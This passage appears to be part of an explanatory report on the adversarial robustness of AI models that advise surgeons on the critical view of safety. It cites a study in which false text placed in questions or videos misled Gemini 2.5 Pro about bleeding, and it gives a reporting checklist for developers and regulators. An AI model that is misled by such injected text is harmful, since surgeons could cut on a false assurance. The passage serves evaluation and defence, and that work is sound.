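A CVS advisor built on one of the models that Zhang and colleagues tested would be very unlikely to pass step 1, because even the best of them misrated 17% of poor views without any attack. If false text misled a better model as often as it misled Gemini 2.5 Pro about bleeding, that model would still need safeguards that catch more than 91% of successful attacks (1 − 2/23).

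The simplest remedy is again to remove the dangerous message, "visible". The advisor would then display only "not confirmed", "cannot assess" or a standing reminder to check all three criteria. An attacker who suppressed "not confirmed" would leave the surgeon with the reminder. This helps only if surgeons don't come to read the reminder as approval. The developer can test this by showing surgeons the reminder in recorded cases with unmet criteria and counting how many decide to cut. If they decide to cut as often as they do after a false "visible", the change hasn't helped.

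### What to report

A single figure such as "77% accurate under attack" is not enough to decide approval. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) requires a robustness claim to specify the system, the behaviour and its acceptance criterion, and the test conditions. Public documents often omit this information. *Regulatory Approval Is Not Enough* (2026) examined FDA summaries of AI devices from 2021 to 2025 for evidence on six principles, including robustness, and found the reporting "limited and uneven".

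The table lists what a developer should report and shows how far the published results for Gemini 2.5 Pro would meet the list.

| Item | What to state | Gemini 2.5 Pro, tested in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Exact version, settings and safeguards | Version of 17 June 2025, default settings, no added safeguards |
| Attack set | Methods, access, effort, and whether the attackers adapted | False text in the question or the video, fixed in advance |
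| Accuracy without safeguards | Ordinary and attacked, for events and event-free cases | Bleeding: 100% and 77%; no bleeding: 90% and 67% |
| Accuracy with safeguards | The same figures, plus silent failures and needless shutdowns | Not tested |
| Worst task | The lowest result, next to the average | On unaltered clips, 40% for intermediate CVS views against an average of 80% |
| Confidence bounds | Based on independent patients, not repeated runs | About 44% to 97% for eight right answers on ten clips |

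The fourth row, which the study leaves empty, matters most for approval. The developer should also state the limit it set before testing, so readers can see whether the system passed. Regulators and hospital security staff need the full attack texts and methods to repeat the tests. The public version can describe the kinds of attack but omit working examples of any that the developer has not yet fixed.
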